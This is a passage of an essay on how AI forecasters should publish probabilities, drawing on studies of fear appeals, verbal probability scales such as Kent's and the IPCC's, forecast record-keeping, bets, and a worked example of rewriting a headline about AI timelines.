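Gallup and Bentley University found that 31% of Americans in 2025 trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Hinton, Amodei and many others were publicly warning about AI in those years, so the warnings didn't stop trust from rising. But far more people also started using chatbots, and a poll can't separate the effect of a forecast from that of a useful product.

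No experiment seems to have compared a hopeful AI forecast with an alarming one and then followed the audience for months or years to see whom they still trusted. Health research has a similar gap, and the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* recommends studying long-term effects. Soares's dinners and book endorsements show only how some people reacted to a frank warning before anyone knew whether it was right.

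Researchers could run such an experiment with forecasts that come due quickly, such as how AI will do on a well-known test within six months. They could give each of several thousand people the forecaster's real probability, a softened one, or a confident statement without a number. After the result, they would tell everyone what had happened, reveal the softening to half of those who had received it, and ask everyone whether they wanted the same forecaster's view on a new question. This would measure how much trust forecasters lose when people discover the softening, which the cases of Fauci and L'Aquila can't show. It still wouldn't show how people react to forecasts about their own death.

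### Does fear or hope move people to act?

Many forecasters want their audience to act as well as to trust them, and they disagree about whether frightening people helps. The largest relevant experiment concerns climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a frightening text about the effects of climate change. Others asked people to imagine the effects close to home, described successful collective action, or had people write a letter for a child to read in the future.

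| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the effects feel close | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing to a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Frightening text | 12.1% |
| Effort on a dull task that paid for planting trees | None | None |

The frightening text was the most effective at getting people to post something online, which takes a few seconds. No intervention got people to do more of the dull task, and several made them do less. The story of successful collective action, which is the closest to a hopeful forecast, can't have improved belief or policy support by more than the small amounts in the table. The effects also depended on what people already believed about the climate.

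If AI warnings work the same way, they will spread much more easily than they change what people do. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, but the climate results suggest that its reach is a poor guide to how many readers would write to a legislator or vote differently. Most people in 2024 had already heard frightening claims about the climate many times, though, so one more text may have had little effect. Someone who hears for the first time that AI researchers fear extinction might react more strongly.

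Studies of health campaigns are more favourable to fear. *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 27,372 people. Frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with an average d of 0.29, and they worked better when they included something effective that people could do. Smokers can stop smoking and drivers can wear seat belts, but someone who hears that there is a 15% chance of losing control of AI has nothing so simple to do. Huang made a similar complaint about AI 2027.

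Hope for its own sake doesn't solve that problem, because a reader who expects things to go well also has no reason to act. A forecaster can instead keep the frightening probability and explain what would lower it. Fiona could tell legislators that she puts the risk at 30% and thinks strict licensing would halve it, which gives them a reason to act and a way to do so. AI 2040 attempts something similar on a much larger scale, but most of its readers can't negotiate a treaty with China. Nobody has tested whether reading it makes them more likely to do the things they can do.

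## What should a forecaster publish?

Most people who forecast in public prefer words such as "likely" or "a serious risk" to numbers. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), people find words more natural and avoid exact numbers because such numbers can look more precise than they are.

### Words for probabilities

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers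 ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent this. They first tried 11 phrases, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they settled on five. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and banned phrases like "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scale made language seem more precise than it is. They also pointed out that many readers think as they do and will miss a carefully chosen shade of meaning. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

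The US intelligence agencies now have an official scale of seven terms, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a different one. The three scales describe the same probabilities like this:

| Probability | Kent | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
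| 15% | No term | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 50% | Chances about even | Roughly even chance | About as likely as not |
| 70% | Probable | Likely | Likely |
| 92% | Almost certain | Very likely | Very likely |

These terms work badly for describing the risk of a disaster. An American intelligence analyst who shared Fiona's estimate of 30% would have to call an AI catastrophe "unlikely". One who shared Christiano's September estimates would write that there was "almost no chance" (4%) of losing control of AI within a year, and that it was "very unlikely" (15%) within three. Those words sound far more reassuring than the numbers do.

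Readers don't interpret the terms as the scales define them either. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had meant. When the sentences gave probabilities only in words, 53% of the answers fell outside the official range. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", which means above 90%, to mean less than 70%. The median answer for "very unlikely", which means below 10%, was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Double negatives in some of the sentences may have added to the confusion.

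Printing the official range beside each term cut the share of wrong answers to 41%. When the researchers printed narrower ranges, readers gave narrower answers, so they notice how precise a forecast is. Budescu later reported the same pattern everywhere in a larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People took the climate panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numbers helped them read the terms as intended.

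A glossary of probability terms is not enough, because readers may not open it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that people in one of Budescu's surveys opened the table of definitions only one time in eight. They tested the probability terms used by American intelligence on 924 people, and the average match between readers' answers and the official ranges was 32% with words alone and 66% with numbers in brackets. A table that readers had to click on helped much less. Mandel and Irwin objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) that this measure penalised readers whose answers were narrower than the official range. Their fairer measure gave 51% and 82%, so the brackets still worked best. But readers could copy the numbers in the brackets, so the experiment shows that they noticed the range, not that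 they would use it well in a decision.

Some people who have to use these scales dislike them. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, calls the American scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and describes sitting through debates over whether something was likely or very likely. When Budescu's international results came out in 2014, the climate panel's authors were divided. One thought the panel should study the results carefully. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change because none of the policymakers from 195 countries had "raised any serious objection". But Kent's colleagues hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either, because each thought they knew what it meant.

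An AI forecaster can avoid most of these problems by stating the number and leaving out the official word. The forecaster should also say how good the evidence is, in a separate sentence. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because a phrase like "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. Fiona could say she puts the risk at 30%, then add in a new sentence that the evidence is thin and another careful person could reach a very different figure.

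A probability doesn't help if the event is vague. Budescu and colleagues point out that people can disagree about a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents because they picture different changes, even if they agree about the probability. The term "AGI" has the same problem, so a forecaster needs to define it clearly enough that someone could later check whether the forecast came true.

### Keeping a record

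A date and a definition let other people check a forecast. Astral Codex Ten remarked that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 post about the years up to 2026 might take it for a "basically reasonable history" of the period. That is impressive, but many people were writing about AI in 2021, and the posts people still discuss are the ones that turned out well. A long record of one person's forecasts, including the bad ones, is better evidence of skill than a single success.

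ODNI requires analysts to say how each major judgement differs from the previous one and what new information or reasoning changed it. Analysts should also name signs that would change the judgement, and must not avoid a difficult question just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The AI Futures Project does much of this voluntarily. Its forecasts have dates, defined milestones and reasons for each change. It has also revised them in both directions, which matters because a forecaster who always revises in the same direction should have made a larger change the first time.

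The group learned the value of records partly from lacking them. When newspapers misreported how its dates had changed, the AI Futures Project had to piece together its authors' past views from old comments and posts. It had to guess Kokotajlo's 2018 median from a 30% chance he had once given for 2040. Lifland had reported a median of 2038 in January 2024 but could no longer remember exactly why it had moved.

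In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues said they tentatively planned to publish quarterly updates. The next came in mid-August, late because the group had been busy with AI 2040, and the one after that in November. In the August update Lifland and colleagues graded more of AI 2027 and listed its errors. The scenario had China concentrating its AI research in one national project by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. It also had the leading AI company secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, which they don't think any real company is. They called their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, though they wondered whether they had picked a poor way to measure it.

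They also disclosed weaknesses in their method. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting an Automated Coder (from the length of tasks AI can do, from how much it speeds up programmers and from company revenue) gave almost the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors admitted that they might have picked inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen some results before settling on one set of inputs.

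The same update revealed a more serious flaw. Until then, the group had not decided whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its supporting documents implied the first, but some authors assumed the second. The group chose the second and edited the documents. Its new forecasts are clearer, but nobody can be sure how much of the change since 2025 comes from new evidence about AI and how much comes from answering a different question.

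All this takes time, and each revision gives journalists another chance to write that the experts have changed their minds. Most readers also never see the updates. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a sceptical reader told Kokotajlo that many people still thought the group was confident about 2027, and suggested putting a tracker on the front page to show how its forecast had moved. A tracker would take little work and would reach people who will never read a long post about methods. It would also be better for someone outside the group to grade the predictions, because authors who grade themselves can decide which ones to leave out.

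### Bets

A public bet makes a forecaster pay for being wrong. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, after inflation. Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarcer and more expensive. All five prices fell, and in 1990 he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The terms were clear, but Simon's win was partly luck, since Ehrlich would have won over most other ten-year periods in the twentieth century.

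It is harder to bet on the end of the world, because someone who correctly predicts it can't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan solved this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who expected the world to end would be better off borrowing from a bank with a lower rate, since they wouldn't have to repay the bank either. Someone who thought the world was safe might still accept Caplan's terms if no bank offered a lower rate. The bet is therefore little guide to how likely either man thinks the end of the world is, though it does publicly commit them to a date.

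Bets on earlier events avoid this problem. In August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, so both could have expected to profit from an even-money bet on whether one would arrive by the end of 2028. But that bet would have shown only that one of them put the probability above 50% and the other below, which readers could already tell from their published medians. Bets are more useful with people who publish no numbers. They can still mislead if the stakes are small, because a pundit may gladly lose $100 for the publicity.

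### A date for reconsidering

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay by Valentine on the forum LessWrong, proposed a test for the community of people worried about AI. If the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", they should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Investors give the instruction in advance because they may not think clearly once they are losing money.

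Valentine suspected that some of the alarm came from personal distress that people had projected onto a real problem. If so, the danger would always seem to be growing and a few years away, and people would keep finding new reasons not to reconsider. Valentine also thought that two decades of frightening people into action had exhausted them and achieved little. Valentine hoped people would agree on a future they wanted as well as one they feared.

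One reader objected that most people with short timelines expected AGI between about 2032 and 2037, so a quiet start to 2028 would not contradict them. Another pointed out that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any about how dangerous it will be. A third thought the advice was backwards, because people who believe there is plenty of time should rest now and work hardest near the end. Valentine admitted having no precise definition of "basically like it does today", and foresaw that people could explain away a quiet 2028 by saying that AI 2027 had worked as a warning.

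The first objection is right about how little a quiet year would have shown. Suppose that a reader in 2025 was equally inclined to trust Eva, who gave AGI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a sceptic who gave it 2%. If AGI didn't arrive, the reader's trust in Eva should fall only from 50% to 44%:

0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.98) = 44%

The date has become a better test since then, because the AI Futures team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a forecaster gives that a 55% chance and it doesn't happen, the same reader's trust should fall to 31%. But Valentine's condition already looks unlikely to be met. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. Even if the staff exaggerate, the world no longer feels much like mid-2025.

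Forecasters can keep the useful part of Valentine's idea by saying in advance how a quiet year would change their own numbers. If 2027 ends without AGI and Eva has learned nothing else, she must drop the 23% she gave to the first two years and scale up the rest proportionally. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2030 then falls from 57% to 44%. If she had spread her last 43% evenly over 2031 to 2070, her median moves from 2030 to 2035. Publishing those figures now would make it harder for her to find excuses later, and harder for critics to call the five-year shift in her median a retreat, since her original forecast already implied it.

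### Labels and disclosure

Many people see only a scenario's title, so it should make clear whether the authors expect the story, hope for it or fear it. "AI 2040: a plan we recommend but don't expect" would do this better than a year and "Plan A". The front page should also give the scenario's probability and what the authors expect to happen instead. A plainer title may attract fewer readers, which is a real drawback for a group that wants to warn the public.

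Labels also need dates, because a scenario's probability changes. The Pacific news agency PINA quotes IPCC chair Jim Skea as saying that the highest emissions in the previous generation of climate scenarios are "no longer considered plausible", partly because of progress in clean energy. He also warned against confusing emissions scenarios with warming scenarios, since the climate could respond strongly even to lower emissions. "Worst case" is similarly unclear for AI. AI 2027's slowdown ending, for example, combines extreme technological change with a good outcome.

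Forecasters should also disclose any personal stake, such as shares, a salary from an AI company or a book on sale. Disclosure may make listeners distrust an honest forecaster more than they should, but it is still better than having a journalist discover the stake.

Finally, readers need to know whether a number is the forecaster's own impression or an all-things-considered view. The simplest way to show this is to publish both. In August the group's model, with inputs chosen by its co-author Brendan Halstead, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and published 60% as an all-things-considered view. Readers who trust the model more than Halstead's adjustment can use the 70%.

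### Rewriting a headline

Suppose that a newspaper interviews Kira, an invented economist, and prints the headline "AI will surpass humans by 2029, but we will manage". It doesn't say what AI will surpass humans at. "Will" makes both halves sound certain, and "we will manage" could be a forecast, a hope or encouragement. Kira actually thinks that AI has only a 35% chance of matching top experts by the end of 2029. She could have given the reporter this statement:

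> I think there is a 50% chance that AI will match top experts at almost all mental work by the end of 2031. My 80% range is 2028 to 2050. I expect us to cope, but I see a 10% chance that by 2050 AI will have killed most people or permanently taken power from them. These figures assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. They are my own judgements, after allowing for other experts' views. If AI still can't finish a month-long software project by itself at the end of 2028, I will move my median to at least 2036. If researchers learn to check reliably whether an AI is hiding its goals, I will halve the 10%. I own shares in two AI companies.

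The reporter could then write "Unless slowed, AI has even chance of matching experts by 2031 and 10% chance of causing disaster, says economist", which is longer and duller than the original but matches what Kira believes.

Her statement has about 130 words and takes most of a minute to read aloud. A broadcaster who gives her 20 seconds leaves room for about 50:

> If nobody slows AI down, I think there's an even chance it will match top experts at almost all mental work by the end of 2031. I expect us to cope, but I think there's a one in ten chance of catastrophe, meaning most people dead or permanently powerless.

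She has cut the range, but listeners can still tell from "an even chance" that she is unsure of the date. She has also cut the signs that would change her numbers and the explanation of how she reached them, but she can publish both online. The presenter can mention her shares when introducing her. She has kept the condition because without it listeners would think that nothing anyone does will affect the date.

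If the presenter interrupts and she has time for only one sentence, she should say the second. She shouldn't shorten it to "I expect us to cope", which leaves out the danger, or to "There's a one in ten chance of catastrophe", which leaves out that she expects things to turn out well. She also shouldn't replace "one in ten" with "very unlikely". That is the correct term on the American scale, but some listeners would take it to mean "no" and others, like the typical volunteer in Budescu's experiment, "one in three".
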